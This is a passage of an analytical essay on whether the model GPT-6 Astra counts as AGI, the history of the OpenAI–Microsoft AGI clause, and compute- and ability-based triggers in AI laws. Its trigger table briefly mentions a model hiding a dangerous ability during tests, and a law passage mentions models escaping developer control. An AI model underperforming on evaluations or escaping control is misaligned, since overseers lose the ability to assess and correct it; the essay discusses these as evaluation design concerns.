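Since Brockman and Huang had named no test, the AGI Society, which supports research on AGI, looked for tests that other people had proposed. On 10 September it published a table comparing them with Astra's results. The tests included Turing's imitation game, Nilsson's employment test, Wozniak's coffee test and the ten tasks in Marcus's bet with Brundage. The AGI Society concluded that there was "no generally accepted empirical test for AGI", and that nobody had directly tested Astra on some of the abilities researchers had proposed. The table's only evidence on the imitation game came from earlier GPT models, as did its only evidence on the Lovelace Test, which requires a machine to create something its designers can't explain by how they built it.

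The available results were uneven. Astra scored 97.6% on the hardest level of FrontierMath, a mathematics test, and 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, a test of computer use. It scored 59.3% on Agents' Last Exam, which consists of professional tasks, and 41.4% on AutomationBench, which is closer to ordinary office processes. 吴 concludes that Astra does very well when the rules are clear and the answers checkable, but still often fails at long tasks with vague goals. This seems like a much milder case of the prover that can't run a shop. However, percentages from different tests are hard to compare, since 41% on a difficult test might be more than most people would score.

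Within days of the release, OpenAI also published a proof addressing the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. The AGI Society points out that a more capable internal model found the proof, and that Astra only helped to formalise and verify it. The proof is therefore evidence of what OpenAI can build, but not evidence that Astra could have found it. People judging AGI by general impression could easily miss that distinction, because OpenAI released Astra and published the proof in the same week.

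### Facts, criteria and interests

Some of the disagreement was about facts. Toby Walsh, an AI researcher at the University of New South Wales, told Information Age he was confident people would find trivial things that an eight-year-old can do and Astra can't. People can settle that by looking for such tasks. Goertzel told Musser that he had been using Astra and that it worked faster than he did but did nothing he couldn't do himself. A machine doesn't have to surpass Goertzel to be as intelligent as a person, so that alone doesn't count against Astra. Goertzel's more serious complaint was that it lacked a creative spark. Axios reports that Astra helped improve a result about the gaps between prime numbers, but people who agreed on what it contributed could still disagree about whether that took a creative spark.

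Most of the disagreement was about criteria. Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google thinks that "We got AGI when we started to have language", by which he means the first large language models. Developers trained these models only to predict the next word, but doing that well required a lot of knowledge about the world. Once a model has mastered language, he argues, people can ask it to do an open-ended range of things. He accepts that humans are different, since people who lose language through brain damage may still be able to do mathematics or play chess.

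Joscha Bach, by contrast, thinks that a truly intelligent system would learn better than people do from much less reading, and would not use vast computing power on simple questions. He and Agüera y Arcas could agree about all of Astra's scores and still give opposite verdicts. Even a machine that learned exactly as well as a person would seem to fall short of Bach's standard.

Gary Marcus replied within hours that Huang had offered "no evidence and no definitions", and pointed to the ten tasks from his bet. Earlier in 2026, Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus had argued in *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated* that claims like Huang's mistake high benchmark scores for real-world flexibility. In *AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent*, the advisory firm Forrester accuses Marcus of moving the goalposts towards superintelligence, because he had also helped to write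 *A Definition of AGI*. Marcus published the tasks in December 2024, so he did not invent them to exclude Astra, but Forrester is right that several are too hard to be requirements for general intelligence.

Forrester concluded that GPT-6 Astra is AGI, using criteria from August 2025. It had defined AGI as software that pursues goals autonomously across domains by learning skills, collaborating and building tools. It judged that Astra builds tools well, learns only within a single session, and collaborates poorly. Forrester deserves credit for writing its criteria down beforehand. But its "competent AGI" label covers systems that work within a specific domain under close supervision, which seems to conflict with a definition that requires autonomy across domains.

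Rebecca Johnson, who studies AI evaluation at the University of Sydney, refused to apply any of the existing standards. She told Information Age that no definition or measure was stable enough to support the claim. OpenAI's phrase "generally smarter than humans", for example, doesn't specify which humans, at which tasks, or with which tools.

People on both sides also had something to gain or lose. Nvidia sells the chips that OpenAI uses, and in 2025 it announced plans to invest up to $100 billion in the company. OpenAI was preparing to sell shares to the public, and Walsh suggested that it needed to "achieve" AGI to keep raising money. Marcus has a bet and his reputation at stake, Agüera y Arcas had already declared the arrival of AGI in 2023, and Forrester's article ends by inviting clients to book a session. These interests are reasons to check their claims, but they don't show who is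 right. Financial interest also doesn't explain why Altman, who runs OpenAI, called the term irrelevant in the same week that his colleague announced the AGI era.

ARC Prize, Forrester and OpenAI all described Astra as a major advance, but they disagreed about whether it was AGI. Several of the best-known participants reached the verdict one would have predicted from their earlier writing. This counts against the expectation that a strong candidate would bring people together. It is also slight evidence that people with firm, published views do not change their standards much as AI improves, although such people have an unusually strong reason to be consistent.

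### Disagreement as evidence

Some people take the argument as a sign that AGI has not arrived, because the real thing would leave nothing to argue about. If they are right, the disagreement should last as long as machines lack something important and end quickly once they don't. This view has some merit, because a machine that could do every job a person can would soon leave Walsh with no examples of things that an eight-year-old can do and a machine can't.

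But how much the disagreement tells us depends on how likely people would be to argue even if AGI had arrived. Suppose that an observer has a fixed definition of AGI, perhaps Nilsson's employment test, and thinks there is a 50% chance that Astra meets it. She expects a public dispute with 95% probability if it doesn't. If she thinks that real AGI would cause a dispute only 10% of the time, then seeing one should lower her estimate to

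(0.5 × 0.1) / (0.5 × 0.1 + 0.5 × 0.95) = 0.10

If she thinks people would argue about real AGI 70% of the time, her estimate should fall only to 42%. The higher figure seems more realistic, because some people won't call a machine AGI unless it is conscious or has a soul, however good its work is.

People might also fail to notice AGI because they got used to its abilities one at a time. A month before Astra's release, Joshua Achiam, OpenAI's chief futurist, suggested that society may already have crossed the threshold without fully recognising it (Achiam and Jaffee, 2026, *OpenAI's Joshua Achiam*). This is possible, and it fits the experiments on adaptation. But the public would also not recognise AGI if it didn't exist yet, so the lack of recognition isn't evidence that he is right.

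The AI safety researcher Geoffrey Irving explains the disagreement differently, comparing it to driving to the Bay Area, the region around San Francisco. Someone setting out from Chicago doesn't need to know exactly where the Bay Area begins, because heading west is good enough. Near the end of the trip, the passengers may start to disagree about whether they have arrived. The border was just as vague when they left, but that didn't matter until they got close.

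This comparison predicts that people will argue more as AI approaches the boundary, mainly about where the boundary is, and the argument over Astra fits that prediction well. Irving's account also predicts that the argument will die down once AI is far enough past the boundary, just as nobody in the middle of San Francisco doubts that they are in the Bay Area. Both accounts therefore predict eventual agreement, but on Irving's account AGI may arrive well before people agree that it has.

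But the argument alone doesn't show that AGI is close, no matter how heated it is. People have argued for thousands of years about what paradise is like, and they also argued about GPT-4 in 2023 and o3 in 2025. We need independent evidence of how close AGI is, such as how much of people's work a system can do.

The comparison with a drive to California also assumes that there is one road and that the border stays in place. AI can get much better at mathematics without getting closer to being able to run a shop. Exposure to AI may also change the standard people use to judge it. If people become stricter, they could still disagree about whether AGI has arrived well after AI has passed their original standard. They might instead become more lenient and all agree that it has arrived before AI meets that standard.

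The two accounts lead to different predictions about Astra. If people disagree because Astra lacks something important, those who use it for longer should discover what is missing, and fewer of them should call it AGI. If they disagree because Astra is near a vague boundary, knowing more about it should not settle the matter, and agreement should come only with more capable systems.

All the verdicts on Astra described here date from the first two weeks after its release, so they can't show whether opinion had changed by December 2026. Finding out would require asking the same people the same question about Astra in both periods, and asking separately about any newer models.

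## AGI as a condition in contracts and laws

Step 5 of the argument is that the recognition standard can't be used as a trigger set in advance. OpenAI and Microsoft used AGI as a trigger in their agreements for almost seven years, while Microsoft put more than $13 billion into OpenAI. They changed their minds several times about who would decide whether AGI had arrived, and how.

### OpenAI's agreements with Microsoft

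In July 2019 OpenAI needed money for computing power but didn't want to shift its focus to building products, so it chose to license some of its "pre-AGI technologies" to Microsoft, as the software developer Willison (2026) recounts in *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause*. Microsoft could profit from what OpenAI invented before reaching AGI, but the deal would not cover AGI itself.

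The 36-page contract became public in the court case between Elon Musk and Sam Altman. According to *Microsoft and OpenAI’s definition of AGI was just revealed* (2026), it defines AGI in almost the same words as OpenAI's charter. The phrase "most economically valuable work" is good enough for a statement of aims, but in a contract somebody has to decide which work counts, how much of it is "most", and whether the system must do the work or only be able to.

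OpenAI said its own board would decide when it had reached AGI. VentureBeat reports that the six directors of its nonprofit were to determine when the company had "attained AGI", after which Microsoft's licences would not cover the new system. The contract defined AGI, but those six people would judge whether the definition had been met. In November 2023 the board dismissed Altman, who was one of the six. By the time he returned as chief executive within a week, only one of the six still had a seat, though the definition had not changed.

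In December 2024, the news site The Information reported that an undisclosed 2023 agreement contained a more concrete test. Willison quotes the report as saying that OpenAI would achieve AGI only when its systems could generate the maximum total profits to which its earliest investors were entitled, about $100 billion. The Decoder describes this test as an addition to the charter's definition rather than a replacement for it. The figure came from documents that OpenAI had given to investors, and the companies' later announcements don't mention it.

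Defining intelligence by profit is silly. Alphabet made about $100 billion in profit in 2024, mostly from advertising, and a machine that could do every human job might earn very little if competitors sold similar machines at cost. A profit test makes more sense as a contract term, because it would have stopped OpenAI from cutting off its investors before they could get their money. It also wouldn't shift as people got used to chatbots. But the test was whether systems *could* generate the profits, so the companies might still have had to argue about a forecast.

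The condition may also have mattered less than it seemed. A source told The Information that Microsoft would have access to anything OpenAI developed by 2030, whether or not it was AGI. That is hard to reconcile with the original plan to exclude AGI from the deal, and we would need to see the agreement to know how it combined the two.

Until October 2025, Fortune (2025) reports, OpenAI alone could decide that it had reached AGI, and Microsoft was reportedly worried that it would do so too early. The companies then announced new terms. According to the joint statement published by OpenAI (2025), an independent expert panel would have to verify any declaration of AGI by OpenAI. Several things depended on AGI:

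- Microsoft's exclusive rights to OpenAI's technology would last until AGI, as would its exclusive right to host the service through which other companies' software uses OpenAI's models.
- The companies' revenue-sharing agreement would last until the panel verified AGI.
- Microsoft's access to OpenAI's confidential research methods would end when the panel verified AGI or after 2030, whichever came first.

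Microsoft would keep its rights to models and products through 2032, including those developed after AGI. The companies thus reduced the consequences of declaring AGI while making it harder for one of them to declare it alone.

OpenAI and Microsoft did not announce who would choose the experts or what definition of AGI the panel would use. The panel would check OpenAI's declarations, which could protect Microsoft from a premature one, but nothing in the announcement let the panel act if OpenAI made no declaration. The companies also agreed that if Microsoft used OpenAI's technology to develop AGI before anyone had declared it, Microsoft's models would be subject to numerical limits on computing power, which engineers can check while planning a model.

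In a joint statement on 27 February 2026, OpenAI (2026) and Microsoft said that the contractual definition of AGI and the process for deciding whether it had arrived were unchanged. They then amended the agreement again. Under the terms that OpenAI (2026) published on 27 April, OpenAI pays Microsoft a share of its revenue through 2030. The payments are subject to a total cap and are "independent of OpenAI's technology progress". Microsoft keeps its licence to OpenAI's models and products through 2032, but the licence is no longer exclusive.

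Willison concluded that the AGI clause no longer had any effect, and Directions on Microsoft (2026) read the wording the same way. They are probably right about the payments and the exclusive licence. But the April announcement doesn't mention AGI, the panel or Microsoft's access to research methods, so that access might still depend on the panel's decision.

When Greg Brockman welcomed reporters to "the AGI era" in September 2026, his words therefore had no obvious effect on what OpenAI owed Microsoft. A year earlier, Microsoft's lawyers would have had to consider whether they counted as a declaration of AGI under the companies' contract.

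This history gives step 5 some support. Two well-advised companies tried using a board, reportedly a profit target, and a panel to decide whether AGI had been reached, then replaced most of the terms that depended on AGI with dates and a cap. But they didn't say why, and they had other things to settle, such as whether OpenAI could sell its products through other cloud companies. There is no public record of the panel judging a system, so we don't know whether it would have done badly.

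### Why people need to know in advance

Companies that dislike a clause can renegotiate it, but people who have to obey a law usually can't. In *Connally v. General Construction Co.* (1926), the U.S. Supreme Court struck down an Oklahoma law that required builders working for the state to pay at least the "current rate" of wages in the "locality". Wages varied from one employer to another, and the law did not specify how far a locality extended. A builder could pay what he honestly thought was the current rate and later learn that he had committed a crime.

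A law that required a licence to build AGI and left officials to recognise AGI would put developers in the same position. Training a large model takes months, and the developer would find out only afterwards whether it had needed a licence. A cautious company might apply every time and a bold one never, without either clearly breaking the law.

Contracts can tolerate more vagueness. Businesses promise each other "reasonable efforts" and leave the details to a court, because listing every situation would take too long. This works fairly well because judges have decided many disputes about such phrases, and lawyers can look them up. There are no such decisions about AGI yet. Step 5 is therefore strongest for laws that punish people and weaker for contracts between parties who trust a third party to settle their disputes.

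### Laws that avoid the word

Lawmakers have mostly written rules for advanced AI without mentioning AGI. The European Union's AI Act, which became law in 2024, regulates "general-purpose AI models", a category that includes many models nobody would call AGI. Developers of models with "systemic risk" have stricter duties, such as testing the models for dangers and reporting serious incidents. The Act presumes that a model has systemic risk if training it took more than 10²⁵ calculations. The developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of reaching that figure, or of learning that it will.

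A developer can argue that its model is not dangerous despite exceeding the threshold, and the Commission can designate a smaller model. The threshold is a proxy for "high-impact capabilities", which the Act defines by comparison with the most advanced models. In Helson's terms, the law makes those models the reference point. A model could qualify one year and fall behind the most advanced models a few years later without having changed. That is reasonable if the danger comes from abilities nobody has defended against yet, but a model that can help people make weapons can still do so after a better one comes out.

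California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, sets the figure at 10²⁶ calculations, ten times as many. It calls models above this level "frontier models" and puts its heaviest duties on developers with yearly revenues of more than $500 million, which must publish their plans for managing catastrophic risks. The harms it covers include incidents that kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or do more than $1 billion in damage, because a model gave "expert-level assistance" in making a biological weapon or escaped its developer's control.

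Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act in the US Senate in September 2025. The bill defines artificial superintelligence as AI that can pursue broad objectives on its own for long periods, match or exceed human cognitive performance in most domains, and potentially change itself in ways that could escape human control. "Most domains" has the same problem as "most economically valuable work". But a developer's duty to submit a system for government testing depends on whether training used more than 10²⁶ calculations, so developers don't have to judge whether the system is superintelligent.

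### One model under four triggers

Suppose a company builds a model called Heron that is mediocre at most office work but very good at breaking into computer systems, including those that control a water company's pumps. Four agreements or laws apply to it, each with a different trigger.

The first asks a panel of nine experts to decide whether Heron is AGI, and they vote six to three that it isn't. Everyone knew the procedure beforehand, but nobody could have known the result, and the same experts might have voted differently before they had spent years using chatbots. Whoever chooses the panel also has considerable influence over the verdict. The verdict has little to do with the water supply, because a machine can be dangerous without being general.

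The second trigger is a score of 85% on a test of office tasks. Heron scores 79% with the test-maker's software and 88% with software from Heron's developer. If the contract doesn't specify which software to use, one side can argue that the trigger has been met and the other that it hasn't. The choice of software changed GPT-6 Astra's score by more than 35 points.

Training compute, the third trigger, is easy to estimate. A common rule of thumb is

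training calculations ≈ 6 × adjustable numbers in the model × pieces of text it learns from

Heron has 70 billion adjustable numbers and learned from 15 trillion pieces of text, so its training took about 6.3 × 10²⁴ calculations, which is below both the European and Californian thresholds. Training on 25 trillion pieces would have taken 1.05 × 10²⁵ calculations and crossed the European threshold. A company that wanted to avoid the extra duties could stop at 23 trillion pieces, or 9.7 × 10²⁴ calculations, and would probably lose very little.

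Experience with AI does not change this arithmetic, but the danger a given number represents does change, because developers keep finding ways to get more out of the same computing power. They can also improve a model after training by letting it reason for longer. Astra's score on ARC-AGI-3 with the standard harness varied widely with the reasoning setting, although the training was the same.

The last trigger is a specific dangerous ability. Testers build a copy of a water company's network, disconnected from the real one. The trigger applies if the model gets control of the pumps in at least 5 of 20 attempts, and Heron does so in 11.

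| Trigger | Can people know it in advance? | Does it drift with exposure? | How could someone game it? | Does it track the harm? | Heron |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Panel's judgement | The procedure, but not the verdict | Yes | Choose friendly experts | Only if the panel considers the harm | No, by 6 votes to 3 |
| Benchmark score | Yes, if the rules cover the software | The score doesn't, but people may lose faith in the test | Train on similar questions | Loosely | Disputed |
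| Training compute | Yes, before training starts | No | Stop just below the limit | Loosely, and less well over time | No |
| Dangerous ability | Yes, for abilities on the list | Hardly, if success is easy to check | Hide the ability during tests | Closely, for harms on the list | Yes |

The ability test works best here partly because the example is about an attack on a water supply. If Heron were also good at persuading lonely people to hand over their savings, this test wouldn't detect it. If the parties wanted to know when a machine could replace their office staff, the benchmark would be more useful, despite its faults.

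Ability tests can also drift when somebody has to judge the result. Whether advice about a weapon amounts to "expert-level assistance" is less obvious than whether a pump has stopped, and people who get expert-sounding advice from chatbots every day may come to expect more of an expert. Testers could reduce this drift by measuring how much further people get with the advice than without it.

Lawmakers can use more than one trigger. Compute is easy to check and developers know it early, so it can determine whose models need testing, while the test results determine what the developers must do next. The weakness of this arrangement is that Heron would not have to be tested unless officials could also select smaller models for testing, as the European Commission can.

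### Comparing the definitions themselves

People who still want AGI itself as a condition need some way to choose among its definitions. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* proposes one, called DAF-AGI. It rates definitions by how well they would settle a public dispute, which is a different question from whether they describe intelligence correctly. It has five criteria:

- **Testability:** competent people could turn the definition into a test and agree on the result.
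- **Breadth:** the system must succeed across very different areas, fixed beforehand, or on tasks it was not prepared for.
- **Autonomy:** the definition makes clear whether a system must set its own goals. Either answer is acceptable.
- **Comparison:** it specifies the standard to meet, such as the median adult or an expert.
- **Stability:** the same rule gives comparable results over time, and nobody can change it after seeing them.

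The paper then discusses a common claim from 2023 to 2025 that AI systems were already AGI because they outperformed a well-educated adult at many cognitive tasks. The table shows the paper's ratings of five kinds of definition and what each would imply about that claim.

| Kind of definition | Testability | Breadth | Autonomy | Comparison | Stability | Were they AGI? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
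| Beats people at chosen tasks | Partial | Low | Low | Low | Low | Yes, if the tasks are accepted as broad enough |
| Does most valuable work (OpenAI's charter) | Partial | Partial | Partial | Partial | Partial | Undecided |
| Google DeepMind's levels | Partial | High | High | Partial | Partial | No, only "Emerging" |
| Matches an educated adult's abilities (*A Definition of AGI*) | High | High | Partial | High | Partial | No |
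| Learns new skills efficiently (Chollet) | High | High | Partial | High | Partial | No |

A sixth position, that AGI has no single useful definition, gives no verdict at all.

In the first and fourth rows, both sides can say they are comparing machines with a well-educated adult, but one side means that the machine beats the adult at many tasks, and the other means that it has no serious gaps where the adult has none. Someone who switches from the first meaning to the second without noticing can make a modest achievement sound like AGI.

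None of the definitions rates "high" for stability, the quality that matters most for a trigger in a contract or law. Chollet's comes close in some ways, since the ARC Prize Foundation publishes each new version of its test and explains the change, but scores can't be compared directly from one version to the next. The definition based on an educated adult uses an established theory of human abilities, but its makers still choose how to adapt the tests to machines and how much each ability counts.

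Some of the ratings are debatable. *A Definition of AGI* is rated "high" for testability, which seems generous because the paper leaves a good deal to the grader's judgement. The "no" verdict under Chollet's definition relied on low ARC-AGI-2 scores from 2025, which no longer support it because programs now score much higher.

The framework's other part is an audit of the people behind a definition. It covers who wrote the definition and who can revise it, who gains from the verdict, who certifies that a system has met the definition, and whether outsiders can check or appeal that decision. The audit gives no score, because a definition can be good even if its author profits from it. OpenAI's arrangement with Microsoft shows why these questions are useful. At first OpenAI wrote the definition, stood to gain from the verdict and made the decision. In 2025 the companies handed part of the decision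 to outside experts, but the experts could verify AGI only after OpenAI had declared it.

A particular concern in the paper is countries that adopt definitions written elsewhere. OpenAI and Microsoft could renegotiate their agreement, but a government that has copied a laboratory's threshold into its own rules may have no say when the laboratory revises it. A country could use a shared definition and keep the right to reject changes, provided it has people who understand the definition well enough to object. The paper doesn't recommend that every country invent its own tests, which would be expensive and make systems harder to compare.

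One person chose the definitions, worded the claim and gave all the ratings. The paper states this, and also that nobody has yet tested whether other people would reach the same ratings. Such a test would be easy to run. If five people applied the criteria separately and disagreed about half the table, the framework would have repeated the original problem across several smaller judgements, although the audit questions would still be worth asking.

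### Dropping the term

Blili-Hamelin and colleagues want researchers to stop using AGI as the main goal of AI research. One of their reasons is "generality debt": people who aim for a tool that can do anything can put off deciding what they want it to do. The term is modelled on "technical debt", programmers' name for a shortcut that saves work now but creates more later. Their argument is about research, but it fits the Microsoft agreement especially well, because OpenAI and Microsoft put off deciding what their AGI condition meant in 2019 and had to keep coming back to it.

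They also argue that a vague goal makes weak science harder to detect, because researchers can present almost any improvement as progress towards AGI. They think incentives can push a field towards goals that nobody has properly justified. Their example is OpenAI's emphasis on economically valuable work, which makes what people will pay for the measure of what is worth building. They want researchers to pursue several specific goals, and more kinds of people to help choose them.

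Replacing the word "AGI" with a specific goal is mostly good advice for contracts and laws. A hospital that buys an AI system to read X-rays can specify how many fractures it may miss, and gains nothing by asking whether the system is AGI. But replacing the word doesn't guarantee a clearer goal. Altman and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, said in 2025 that they wanted a fully autonomous AI researcher by March 2028. The Decoder reports that they planned to "define what that means" when they got there. Even Blili-Hamelin and colleagues suggest that if the field needs one shared goal, it could be to support and benefit human beings, which is considerably vaguer than AGI.

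Vagueness is less of a problem for planning than for contracts and laws. A town's flood insurance policy may need to specify a river level in metres, but the town can build a higher bridge and keep boats ready without deciding exactly how much water makes a flood bad. Similarly, a government can retrain workers and protect its power stations because very capable AI may be coming, even if its advisers disagree about what "AGI" means. If it waits until everyone agrees, it will probably start too late.

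*Definitional alignment before capability alignment* similarly distinguishes between the uses of a term. A term used to coordinate work can be vague, but one used to settle a dispute needs to be precise. A term that triggers safety measures can err on the side of caution fairly often, because an unnecessary safety test usually does less harm than a disaster. This partly answers step 5. A panel with shifting standards would be a poor way to decide who owns a technology worth billions, but it might be an acceptable way to decide when to run more tests, particularly if any two of its nine members could order them.

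Vague plans can do harm if people forget that they are vague. A minister who hears that AGI will arrive in 2030 may imagine a machine that can staff a hospital, while the forecaster meant one that passes a list of tests. They could plan together for years before discovering that they meant different things. So even planners should say what they expect machines to do, though they needn't agree on whether to call it AGI.

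### Revising a definition on a schedule

A definition of AGI that nobody can change will eventually be wrong. If a 1976 contract had defined AGI as a machine that could beat the world chess champion, the parties would have had to accept Deep Blue as AGI in 1997. But if people can change a definition whenever they like, they can change it to avoid an inconvenient result. One compromise is to revise it only on set dates and keep the old version in force until then.

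Statisticians do something like this when they measure inflation. Britain's Office for National Statistics updates its basket of goods every year because what people buy changes. It links the new basket to the old one so that a change in its contents doesn't look like a change in prices.

A definition of AGI could have a similar link. Suppose the parties keep recordings of 40 performances by AI systems, from feeble to excellent, with the systems' names removed. Twelve of them are good enough for AGI under the old definition, and seven under a proposed new one. Whoever proposed the change would have to list the five that no longer qualify and explain why. They could justify excluding a performance by showing that a much simpler program can do the same thing by looking up the answers, but not by saying that it no longer seems impressive.

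The recordings could also show the parties whether the panel's standard has moved. If the panel accepts 12 of them in 2027 and only 7 in 2029, under the same definition, its members have become stricter. The parties could then make a correction, somewhat as surveyors did for their steel tapes, based on the panel's own judgements instead of those of students looking at dots. The correction would be rough, since the panel might remember the recordings or have learned something about how the systems worked. It also couldn't predict how the next generation of AI would affect the panel.

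The rules for changing the definition matter as much as the dates. Under DAF-AGI's stability criterion, people should record each change, make sure that older results still make sense, and apply the new version only to future results. It would also be wise to forbid changes once somebody has submitted a system for judgement, because a company that was about to lose money could otherwise claim a flaw in the definition to get it changed.

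Some laws already provide for their own revision. The EU AI Act lets the Commission change its compute threshold as technology improves. SB 53 requires California's Department of Technology to recommend each year, starting by January 2027, whether the legislature should update definitions such as "frontier model". Neither law guarantees a good revision, and companies will lobby over both, but they will have to argue about a written text.

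Parties to a contract can also limit how much depends on the definition. Under the 2025 terms, Microsoft's access to OpenAI's research methods was to end when the panel verified AGI or after 2030, whichever came first, so it would have ended even if the panel had never agreed.
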